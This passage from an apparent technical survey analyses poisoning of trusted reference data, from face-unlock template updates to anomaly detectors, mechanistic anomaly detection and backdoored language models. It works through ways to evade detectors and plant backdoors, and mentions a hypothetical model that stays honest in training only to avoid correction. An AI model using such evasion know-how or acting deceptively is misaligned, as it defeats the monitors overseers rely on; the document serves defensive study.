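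### A stricter update threshold

A system can require a closer match for updating the template than for unlocking, which limits how far each fake can move the template. This greatly lengthens an attack on a matcher that compares new samples with the mean of the stored ones. It slows an attack on a nearest-sample matcher much less, because each accepted fake gives the next one a starting point closer to the attacker.

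Biggio and colleagues found in 2012 that a strict threshold only delays an attacker who knows its value. The formulas may understate the protection against a real attacker, because a disguise has to come much closer to the victim's face to pass a strict threshold, and most disguises designed on one network failed to pass even another network's ordinary threshold. Lovisotto and colleagues used a single threshold for unlocking and updating, so their experiment can't show by how much. They also listed ways to make the fakes harder to produce, such as training the network on disguised faces or checking for the unnatural sharpness of printed glasses, but did not test these defences.

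The genuine user bears the cost, because in tests on both typing and faces a strict threshold also blocked most genuine updates.

### Confirming updates with a PIN or passcode

Requiring a passcode before an update stops an attacker who doesn't know it, however good the disguise. But Face ID on an iPhone requires the passcode only for updates after a near miss, not for those after a successful match. The fakes in Lovisotto and colleagues' attack already match, so they would be added without a passcode, and the main obstacle would be that added captures expire. Apple's original Face ID guide gave nearly the same rules. According to Apple, the fingerprint reader also expands its map of the finger with each use.

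In Windows Hello, the user starts the update. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* tells people whose faces no longer match to sign in with a PIN or password and then choose "Improve recognition" in the settings, which adds another face template. Lovisotto and colleagues say Windows Hello requires the PIN or password before an update, but the current instructions don't mention a second PIN prompt at the re-scan. If Windows did not require one, anyone who found the computer unlocked could add their own face.

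Occasional confirmed updates seem to be enough for faces. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* recommends extra enrolments for people who sometimes wear certain glasses, whose faces have changed markedly, or who use the device in strong near-infrared light such as sunshine. The document reports a false reject rate below 5% and a false accept rate below 1 in 100,000, but not how long after enrolment these rates hold. A typing template becomes outdated within weeks, so it would need confirmation much more often.

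A correct passcode doesn't prove that the face in front of the camera is the owner's. A partner or colleague who has learned the passcode might add their own face. This gains them little at first, because the passcode already opens the device, but the added face could still work after the owner changes the passcode. The owner would have to reset face recognition as well.

### Limiting how far a run of updates can move the template

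Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, proposed a defence that judges several updates together. Russu, one of the co-authors, sets out the rule in detail. Let mᵢ be the template's mean after update i. The system compares it with the mean k updates earlier and requires

‖mᵢ − mᵢ₋ₖ‖ ≤ R

If the mean has moved further than R, the system restores the earlier mean and can alert an administrator. Otherwise, it keeps the new mean, and the centre of the permitted region moves forward by one update.

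The rule relies on the assumption that genuine samples vary in many directions, while poisoned samples all push the same way. With a finite window of n = 100 samples and an update radius of 1, an attacker at full speed moves the mean by k/n after k updates, which is 1 radius after 100 updates. Genuine samples at a typical distance of 0.7 from the mean, in unrelated directions, mostly cancel out and move it by at most about √k × 0.7/n, or 0.07 radii after the same 100 updates. A limit of R = 0.2 would easily separate the two.

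An attacker who knows R can stay within it by moving the mean 0.2 radii per 100 updates. Reaching a target that took 200 inputs would then take 1,000, but the rule doesn't limit how far the mean can eventually move, because the permitted region moves with it. Russu acknowledges that fakes placed closer to the template can get past the rule, but argues that the extra effort required still improves security.

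The published test used one attacker and one victim. After a few ordinary attempts by the victim and by impostors, the attacker began submitting fakes at full speed. The system detected the attack after four updates and restored an earlier template. The test didn't measure how often the rule would discard a real user's changes.

Lovisotto and colleagues consider this a serious gap. They found that photographs of a person with a moustache form a separate cluster in feature space from clean-shaven photographs of the same person. In the example above, suppose a new moustache shifts a user's average face by 0.5 radii. The mean would move about 0.32 radii in 100 updates, which exceeds the limit, so the system would restore the clean-shaven template. It would do so again each time the template began to adapt to the moustache.

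The rule also measures the wrong quantity for a nearest-sample matcher, because two fake images can get an attacker accepted while barely moving the mean of all the stored images.

### Restoring a safe copy after too many false rejects

The system could instead watch for harm to the genuine user, as in Kloft and Laskov's cap on false rejects. The limit they derived for this defence holds even if the attacker knows how the system works.

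To apply this rule, a system needs inputs it knows to be genuine. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a biometric login has no separate set of trusted samples. A designer could set some enrolment images aside, but they would go out of date along with the original template. A phone could also count how often the owner has to enter the passcode after a rejection, but an impatient owner may enter it without waiting for the face check.

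Monitoring false rejects can reveal an attack that replaces the victim. But even with perfect knowledge of the genuine samples, it would miss an attack that only adds the attacker to a nearest-sample matcher that never discards images, because the matcher still accepts every genuine image it accepted before.

A mean matcher rejects a few more genuine images, but usually too few to notice. Suppose a phone restores its safe copy if it rejects more than five of the owner's last 100 attempts. An attack that replaces the owner and causes 40% of attempts to fail will almost certainly trigger this rule. An attack that raises the false reject rate from 1% to 2% has only about a 1.5% chance of triggering it in any 100 attempts. The attack in Lovisotto and colleagues' experiment was much closer to the second case.

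A safe copy must also predate the attack. If an attacker adds one fake a week, a copy from last month may already contain several. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but it omits more of the owner's genuine changes.

### Checking the direction of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a different check, based on the direction of each update. To bring the template closer to the attacker's face, poisoned samples must lie on roughly the same side of it. For each new sample xᵢ, the system computes its difference from the current mean, dᵢ = m − xᵢ. It then computes the cosine of the angle between successive differences,

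cos θ = (dᵢ · dᵢ₊₁) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dᵢ₊₁‖)

The cosine is 1 when both samples lie in the same direction from the mean, and 0 when their directions are at right angles. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspect samples.

Suppose each poisoned sample lies one radius from the mean, with a component of 0.8 towards the attacker and 0.6 in a direction unrelated to the other samples. The cosine between two such samples' offsets from the mean is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two photographs of a user with a beard might share a component of 0.5, which gives a cosine of 0.25. If sunglasses produce a shared component of 0.7, the cosine is 0.49, much closer to that of the poisoned samples.

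To measure false alarms, the researchers sorted the victims' other photographs by estimated age, pose, facial hair and glasses. Each sequence of genuine updates contained photographs that shared one of these features, in random order. They compared 1,132,994 genuine updates with the poisoned sequences from their attack. The table gives the equal error rates, measured at the setting where the share of genuine updates the detector wrongly flags equals the share of poisoned updates it misses.

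| Cause of genuine change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the higher rates for glasses mainly to sunglasses, which are rarer in the networks' training data, so the networks have not learned to ignore them. A threshold chosen on one network usually worked about as well on another. The worst result came from applying a threshold chosen on VGG16 to ResNet-50, which raised one of the two error rates to 13.9% overall and 27% for glasses.

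With the threshold at the equal error rate for all sequences, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection attempt, when the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own images. This detection rate is higher than expected from the table. Two injected samples give only one cosine, so a detector that missed 7.7% of poisoned pairs at every stage would miss 7.7% of attacks at this point. The first pair may be easier to detect than later ones, but Lovisotto and colleagues don't explain the difference.

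### How far to trust the 99% figure

The attackers in this test took no steps to avoid the detector, so the 99% figure applies only to attackers who ignore it. An attacker with precise control could alternate between samples 45 degrees to one side of the direct line and 45 degrees to the other. Successive samples would be at right angles, with a cosine of 0, and each would still move the mean 71% as far towards the target as a sample on the direct line. Against a mean of ten images, an attacker whose face starts 1.5 radii away would need 11 fakes instead of seven. Printed glasses may not allow such fine control, so this calculation doesn't show that the detector would fail in practice.

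The owner's normal use of the phone could also hide an attack. The poisoned sequences contained no samples from the owner, but on a real phone the owner's samples would often fall between the attacker's. The detector compares only successive updates, so it would not compare two fakes separated by a genuine sample. An attacker who added one fake per visit would benefit from this without planning to.

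The system could compare every pair among its last ten updates, but that makes 45 comparisons. If each comparison has a 7% false alarm rate and they are independent, about 96% of groups of ten updates would produce at least one false alarm. To keep the rate for the whole group at 7%, the designer would have to reduce the rate per comparison to about 0.16%, and the detector would miss more attacks.

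Even the original design regularly raises false alarms. At a 7% false alarm rate, a phone that considers ten updates a day wrongly discards about five of the 70 it considers each week, or about ten if the owner is wearing glasses that the network handles badly. Discarding five genuine updates a week does little harm. But across 10,000 phones, the detector would raise about 49,000 false alarms a week, so an alarm alone would be a poor reason to lock a device or accuse anyone of tampering.

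The true rate could be higher or lower. Real users vary in several ways at once, which should make successive samples less alike than photographs chosen for a shared feature. But someone who unlocks a phone twice in five minutes is probably in the same light, holding it at the same angle and wearing the same glasses, which would make successive samples more alike. We can't tell which from the large number of genuine updates, because they came from about 200 victims in 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, so each victim's photographs appeared about five times on average.

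### Robust statistics

A mean is easy to poison because every sample affects it in proportion to its distance from the mean. Robust statistics uses estimates, such as the median, that a minority of bad samples can't move far. Suppose ten genuine images lie at −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 along the line towards an attacker. Three fakes, each placed one radius ahead of the current mean, land at 1.00, 1.09 and 1.17. They move the mean from 0 to 0.25, but the median only to 0.1. More fakes can't push the median past 0.4 until there are as many fakes as genuine images.

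Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, applied this idea to a monitor that looks for denial-of-service attacks, floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. Every five minutes, the monitor records the traffic on each link of a network as a vector y. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most. If yₐ is the part of y that these directions leave unexplained, the monitor raises an alarm when

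‖yₐ‖² > Q

The directions and the threshold Q form the reference, and operators typically recompute them every week.

An attacker can poison this reference by adding junk traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along the route of a planned flood. The extra variation makes the monitor treat that route as one of the normal directions. When the flood comes, less of it falls outside the normal directions, so the monitor may miss it.

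ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the largest variance. For values r₁ to rₙ,

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

In the example above, the three fakes double the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.53, while the MAD rises only from 0.30 to 0.45. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to find the centre of the data and to set Q. If only the centre were robust, an attacker could still corrupt the reference through the threshold.

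Rubinstein and colleagues tested both monitors on 2004 traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. They trained the monitors on one week of poisoned traffic, then simulated floods on each of the 144 routes in each of the next week's 2,016 five-minute intervals. The best-informed attacker knew all present and future traffic and could add chaff to any link. This attacker increased the ordinary monitor's miss rate tenfold, to 38%, by raising average link traffic by 10%. With 30% more traffic, the monitor missed over 90% of floods. The researchers consider such complete knowledge unrealistic and expect so much chaff to attract attention. They found that an attacker who could see only one link still did quite well.

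Poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE's reference, and without an attack ANTIDOTE's error rates were almost the same as the ordinary monitor's. This is good evidence that robust statistics can protect a reference with little loss of accuracy when genuine behaviour is fairly stable. But the attacks were meant to increase variance, which the ordinary monitor relies on, and the researchers derived the best-informed attack for that monitor. Chaff designed to shift medians would be a harder test.

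The evidence is also weaker for slow attacks. Rubinstein and colleagues tested frog-boiling, in which the attacker adds a little more chaff each week, on artificial traffic with no lasting changes from week to week. They used artificial traffic because the real traffic changed too much over six months for the ordinary monitor to work consistently. They acknowledge that a learning system has difficulty distinguishing harmless drift from poisoning.

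A face template based on medians would have the same difficulty. If it held 100 old images and never discarded any, it would barely adjust to a new beard until about 100 bearded images had arrived. If it kept only the ten latest images, it would adapt after five or six bearded ones, but an attacker alone with the phone could take it over just as quickly. Medians would not help a nearest-sample matcher, because it doesn't use a centre.

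### Ranking the defences

Requiring a PIN or passcode to confirm updates has the strongest case, although the case rests on reasoning about access rather than a measured success rate. An attacker who lacks the passcode isn't helped by knowing it is required. A strict update threshold comes second for matchers that use a mean, because it delays even an attacker who knows the threshold. The heavy burden it places on genuine users is also well documented.

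The direction-based detector ranks third. It has the largest test on faces and a measured false alarm rate, but the attackers in that test did not try to evade it. Robust statistics comes next, because it worked well on network traffic but may not work as well on biometric templates. Monitoring false rejects is sound in theory against attacks that displace the genuine user, but the 2020 experiment is evidence against it when the attacker is added without displacing the user. The limit on runs of updates ranks last because the evidence for it comes from one attacker-victim pair and its designers knew how to get past it.

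Combining two of these defences could reduce the drawbacks of each. A phone could ask for the passcode only when the direction-based detector flags an update. At a 7% false alarm rate and ten updates a day, the owner would enter the passcode about five extra times a week, and the phone could keep genuine updates that it would otherwise discard. An attacker who avoided the detector would not be asked for the passcode, so a system with more to protect should require confirmation for every lasting change.

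## AI detectors built from a small set of trusted examples

Some AI detectors have an enrolment step much like a phone's. Their builders fit them to a set of trusted examples, and the detectors flag inputs that differ too much from that set. A bad example in the set does the same kind of harm as a morphed photograph in a passport. Unless the detector keeps learning after deployment, an attacker has to get bad examples into the set before the builders fit the detector.

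### Fitting a detector to a network's activations

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A detector can learn what these numbers normally look like. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built several such detectors for language models. In the simplest, they ran the model on trusted prompts and recorded the activations x₁ to xₙ at each layer. They then computed the mean and the covariance matrix,

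μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

Σ = [(x₁ − μ)(x₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − μ)(xₙ − μ)ᵀ] / n

The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. For a new input x, the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

and flags the input if d(x) exceeds a threshold. The averaging face matcher uses a similar rule, but the Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the normal variation in that direction.

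Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2), because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions. With a threshold of 3, the detector accepts the first point and flags the second.

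Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, too many for a small clean set to give a reliable estimate of how they all vary together. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by reducing each layer to a single number, the output of a simple classifier that reads the activations, before fitting the mean and covariance.

### How a few bad examples widen the accepted region

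Now suppose that some of 100 trusted examples are bad, and that all the bad ones lie at (2, −2). They pull the mean slightly towards themselves, but they do more damage through the covariance, because the detector learns that activations sometimes move in opposite directions. If a share ε of the set is bad and the bad point's original distance was D, its new distance is given by

d² = (1 − ε)D² / (1 + εD²)

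The table also shows how far the accepted region extends from the original mean towards the bad point, which is 2.83 away in a straight line.

| Bad examples in 100 | Mahalanobis distance of the bad point | Reach of the accepted region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.3 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.41 |
| 8 | 3.0 (just under) | 2.86 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.13 |

With eight bad examples, the detector accepts the behaviour it was meant to catch. Making the bad examples more extreme hardly helps the defender, because d² stays below (1 − ε)/ε however large D is. For a point that makes up 10% of the set, d is always below 3. Bad examples scattered in unrelated directions would do less harm, since each would widen the accepted region in a different direction.

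Poisoning does more damage when the detector's threshold is also chosen from the trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) suggests, as one option, a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted examples. If identical bad examples made up 6% of the set, flagging them would exceed the 5% limit, so the threshold would have to rise until the detector accepted them.

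### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

A model can produce an ordinary output through an abnormal computation. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag such outputs by examining how the model produced them. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model normally predicts an image of the diamond based on a prediction that the diamond will stay in place, but it might predict the same image based on a prediction that a thief will tamper with the cameras. The model's computation should differ between the two cases.

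ARC proposes finding an explanation for the model's normal predictions and then testing whether that explanation also covers a new prediction. This differs from checking whether the input is unusual, because a model might handle an odd input normally or a familiar one abnormally. Finding the normal explanation requires a dataset in which the diamond always appears on camera because it really is there, and ARC assumes that such a dataset exists.

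The assumption is harder to satisfy for a deceptive model, one of the cases ARC hopes to catch. Suppose a model answers honestly during training only because it expects to be changed if it lies. Every answer in the trusted set is then correct, but the strategy behind them is already the one the detector should find. ARC hopes the detector would still notice when the model begins to lie, because answers during training vary with the model's beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and later answers vary with its strategy. Nobody can tell from the trusted answers whether such a model would work this way inside. In a later overview of its research, ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

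### Results on language models

Researchers can't easily obtain models that deceive without being trained to, so they train a known abnormal behaviour into models and test whether a detector finds it. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The trusted set held only easy questions with names from the first group. The test used hard questions and names that did not appear in the trusted set.

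Johnston and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal input a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. One of the better detectors, which also used the unlabelled test data, averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were below 0.8 and often close to 0.5. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and they conclude that the technique isn't ready for high-stakes use.

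Their trusted sets also did not represent the inputs the detectors would face, even though every example was genuine. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector fitted to the easy questions could treat a normal "false" as strange.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues got much better results with a different method, which they tested on models with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on each trusted example and on the new input. The loss measures how poorly the changed model predicts the original output. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags inputs whose losses correlate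 weakly with those of the trusted examples. The table compares its AUROC with that of a Mahalanobis detector on Gemma 2-2B, a small language model.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis detector | Loss correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed trigger phrase, fully learned | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Trigger is a biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, with training to hide it | 0.660 | 1.000 |

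In the last case, the researchers trained the model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. They did not train it to fool the new method, so the perfect score applies only to attacks aimed at the older kind of detector. The new method takes about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using the new method to confirm its alarms.

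The method needs 313 trusted examples for the comparison and 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes to the weights. The size of the second set matters for security because thousands of examples are much harder to inspect than hundreds.

### When the trusted set contains the trigger

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also contaminated a trusted set on purpose, though only for an image classifier. They replaced some of the 2,500 trusted images with ones containing the trigger that the detector was supposed to find. One version of their method averages an input's correlation with all the trusted images, while another averages within each class and takes the highest average.

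| Share of trusted set with the trigger | AUROC, average over all images | AUROC, best class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

The researchers describe this as graceful degradation, but it looks less graceful if we count mistakes. With a clean set, the best-class version ranks 0.3% of pairs of normal and triggered images in the wrong order. At 5% contamination, it ranks 12.2% of them in the wrong order. The more accurate version was also more fragile, probably because a few bad images affect the average for one class more than the average for the whole set.

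Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. An attacker therefore has to plant examples of the same backdoor they want to protect, and accidental contamination with something else should do little harm.

Some defences fail much more abruptly. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that need a clean set of images to counter poisoned training data. The table shows how the defences performed when the set was clean and when it contained a few bad examples.

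| Defence and measure | Bad examples in the set | Clean set | Contaminated set | No defence or guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency Detector: poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
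| MW-Net: accuracy despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

A single bad image made the Frequency Detector far worse than guessing. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both repair a backdoored model by adding a trigger to some of the clean images and retraining the model to ignore it. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, which, according to Zeng and colleagues, makes it easier for the bad examples to cancel the repair. The contamination rate alone is thus a poor guide to the damage, so builders have to test each defence with bad examples in its clean set. Zeng and colleagues report only one contamination level per defence, so their results don't show the level at which each one begins to fail.

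These experiments all used images. Language-model defences also assume that the trusted set is clean. In *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), for example, the defender has a private clean dataset. But there seem to be no published tests of language-model detectors whose trusted set contains bad examples.

### Anomaly detectors trained on contaminated data

Ordinary anomaly detectors, which learn from records of normal activity, provide more evidence on gradual contamination. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe the usual model. A supposedly normal dataset is really a mixture,

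P = (1 − ε)P_normal + εP_anomalous

where ε is the contamination rate. Researchers typically test rates from 0% to 20%. In a collection of 57 language and image datasets that Patra and Ben Taieb cite, the median share of anomalies was 5%, so a builder who simply assumed that such data was clean could easily start with several per cent of bad examples.

Contamination of even a few percent can do serious damage. *ContraLog* (2026) presents a detector that learns from computer logs. The detector's performance fell moderately with up to 2% contamination and more steeply from 3%. At 5%, its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell to 62%. *IMPACT* (2026) reports that the performance of other time-series detectors declined steadily as contamination rose from 2% to 10%.

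How well a detector withstands poisoning also depends on its type. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on data from a water treatment testbed. The researchers added attack records to the normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its size. Detectors that judge an input by its distance from nearby training examples, or by how densely those examples lie, degraded most. The nearest-sample face matcher has a similar weakness. Detectors based on principal component analysis held up relatively well, as did several others that summarise the whole dataset. A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination.

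The good result for principal component analysis may not hold against a deliberate attacker like the one in Rubinstein and colleagues' test of network monitors. Ozbek and colleagues chose attack records at random or by their closeness to the average, without optimising them against any detector. They also set the thresholds with clean, labelled data, which someone building a detector from a contaminated dataset may not have.

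### Shared training with a root dataset

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes, or updates, to a central server. A malicious participant can send a harmful update. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean set of its own, called the root dataset, with 100 examples by default. In each round, the server computes its own update g₀ from this data and scores each participant's update gᵢ by its direction,

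sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

It rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes their average, weighted by these scores. An update that points away from g₀ gets no weight, and a participant can't gain influence by sending a very large update. On several datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as one trained without an attack, even when 40% to 60% of participants were malicious and knew the defence.

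FLTrust relies on 100 root examples instead of on the majority of participants. Suppose bad root examples turned the server's update 60 degrees away from the direction of the honest participants. The honest participants' scores would fall to 0.5, while an attacker who followed the corrupted direction would score 1 and count twice as much. Beyond 90 degrees, the server would ignore the honest participants. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned root dataset, but they did not measure the effect.

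The table shows the share of test images that the trained model misclassified when the root examples were genuine but came too often from one class. The task had ten classes, and attackers made up 20% of the participants.

| Share of root dataset from one class | Error with no attack | Error with attackers who know the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
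| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

An error of 90% is no better than guessing. With a strongly unbalanced root dataset, training failed even though nobody attacked it and every example was correct. An auditor who checked the examples one by one would have found nothing wrong.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) avoids the imbalance by setting aside 100 images of each class from the data used in an earlier, clean stage of training. This takes the provider little effort, but the root dataset is only as trustworthy as the data from that stage.

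### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The percentage of bad examples in a model's training data can be the wrong measure of contamination. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

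The attack's success in fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

This result doesn't carry over directly to a clean set, because the mean and covariance depend on the share of bad examples, so adding clean data weakens their effect. In the earlier example, five bad examples among 100 reduce the bad point's distance from 6.3 to 3.6, but five among 1,000 reduce it only to 5.8. A set of fewer than 250 examples isn't necessarily safe, since one bad image in 100 defeated the Frequency Detector. If the detector is a trained neural network, it may behave more like the language models, and extra clean data may not offset the bad examples.

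A builder who draws a clean set at random from a huge training collection is unlikely to include a poisoned document. In the 13-billion-parameter case, about 1.6 in a million documents would be poisoned if all were of similar length, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing one. The risk can be much higher with fine-tuning data. If 250 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. An attacker who knew which examples the builder planned to use could also target them directly.

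Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not establish whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data weakened some of them.

### Sifting out the bad examples

A builder who can't obtain a clean set may try to extract one from contaminated data. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing automated methods on poisoned image collections and found that many of the selections were worse than random selection. Their method, Meta-Sift, searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Poisoned examples differ from clean ones in their labels or features, so a model trained only on clean data should predict them poorly.

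Under each of 12 attacks, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from a collection of 50,000, none of them poisoned. Defences that used the selected images worked almost as well as they did with a truly clean set. In one test, the Frequency Detector identified 89% of poisoned images with either the truly clean set or the sifted one, compared with 45% with a random selection.

Meta-Sift can be this precise because it needs to find only a few clean examples and can leave out anything doubtful. When Zeng and colleagues had it select more images, some poisoned ones got through. It also assumes that most of the data is clean and that poisoned examples are recognisably different. The second assumption suits known attacks better than an attack designed to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones.

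*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a filter that doesn't need an estimate of the contamination rate, as many earlier methods do. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and reconstructs it, and tracks how the similarity between each example and its reconstruction changes early in training. The filter then removes every example whose pattern of change is rare. Such a filter could also remove unusual but legitimate examples, and the detector would later raise false alarms on similar inputs. *IMPACT* instead relabels suspected bad examples as known anomalies and trains the detector on them. On some datasets, the detector improved as contamination rose because it had more anomalies to learn from.

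### Using several independent sources

A second source of evidence can compensate for a contaminated set that the builder can't clean. Patra and Ben Taieb leave the finished detector as it is and adjust its score for each new input,

adjusted score = s(x) + T(x)/β

where s(x) is the detector's score for how normal the input looks, T(x) is a similar score from another source, such as a general image model, and β sets how much weight the second source gets. This helps only if the second source tends to favour normal inputs, and that source then becomes another reference the builder has to trust.

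In *CELEST* (2022), a federated system for detecting network threats, participants keep separate trust datasets and use them to check the shared model. One participant's data may reveal an attack that another's misses. If each of three sets independently had a 10% chance of containing the attacker's examples, all three would be contaminated 0.1% of the time. A system that built a detector from each set and raised an alarm whenever any of them did would then be hard to disable by poisoning. If each detector independently flagged 1% of normal inputs, the system would also raise almost three times as many false alarms as a single detector. The protection largely disappears if all three sets come from the same supplier or public dataset.

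### Checking examples by hand

If a share ε of a large set is bad and an auditor checks n examples at random, the probability of seeing at least one bad example is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad example, an auditor needs 299 random checks at 1% contamination, 59 at 5%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. An auditor who checks 300 examples and finds none bad can be fairly confident that the contamination rate is below 1%. That isn't enough for I-BAU, which failed at 0.8%. Sampling saves almost no work for a very small set, because an auditor has to look at 95 of 100 images to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one.

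The calculation assumes the auditor recognises every bad example. Zeng and colleagues tested this assumption with 48 professional data labellers, who inspected sets of 1,000 images in which 10% were poisoned. When the attack changed the labels, or both the labels and the images, the labellers missed about 8% to 11% of the poisoned images. When it changed only the images, they missed over 86%, which is close to guessing. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

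For the attacks that changed both, inspection would leave about 11 poisoned images among roughly 830, or 1.3%, which is still more than the share that disabled I-BAU or MNTD. For attacks that changed only the images, contamination would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. An auditor who misses 86% of bad examples would need over 2,100 random checks for a 95% chance of noticing 1% contamination, compared with 299 for an auditor who misses none.

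Auditing is harder still for mechanistic anomaly detection. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that its users have to trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs. In Johnston and colleagues' experiment, the faulty rule of thumb often gave the correct answer, so an auditor who checked only the answers would let those examples into the trusted set.

Cao and colleagues recommend that a provider have its own employees create and label the root dataset, which is practical because FLTrust needs so few examples. No outsider handles the set, just as no outsider handles a passport photograph taken at the counter. The provider still has to guard against a dishonest employee and make sure the examples cover the inputs the system will receive. For a language-model detector, employees can write the prompts themselves, but the activations still come from the model being checked.

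## Reference models and answer keys

Some checks compare an AI system with a single fixed reference that everyone treats as correct. The reference may be published model weights (the numbers a network learns in training), an earlier version of the same model, or a list of right answers.

### Testing which model a service runs

Many people use large language models through an API, which takes prompts and returns text. They can't see which model produced the text. A provider can save money by replacing the model it advertises with a smaller one, or with a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision.

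Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies from each. The test then measures how far apart the two collections are by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token, a word or part of a word. Let P be the trusted copy, Q the service, and S(P, Q) the average number of matches between a reply from P and one from Q. The distance is

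S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2·S(P, Q)

Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word reply. The trusted copy answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If both answered in the same proportions, the distance would be 0.

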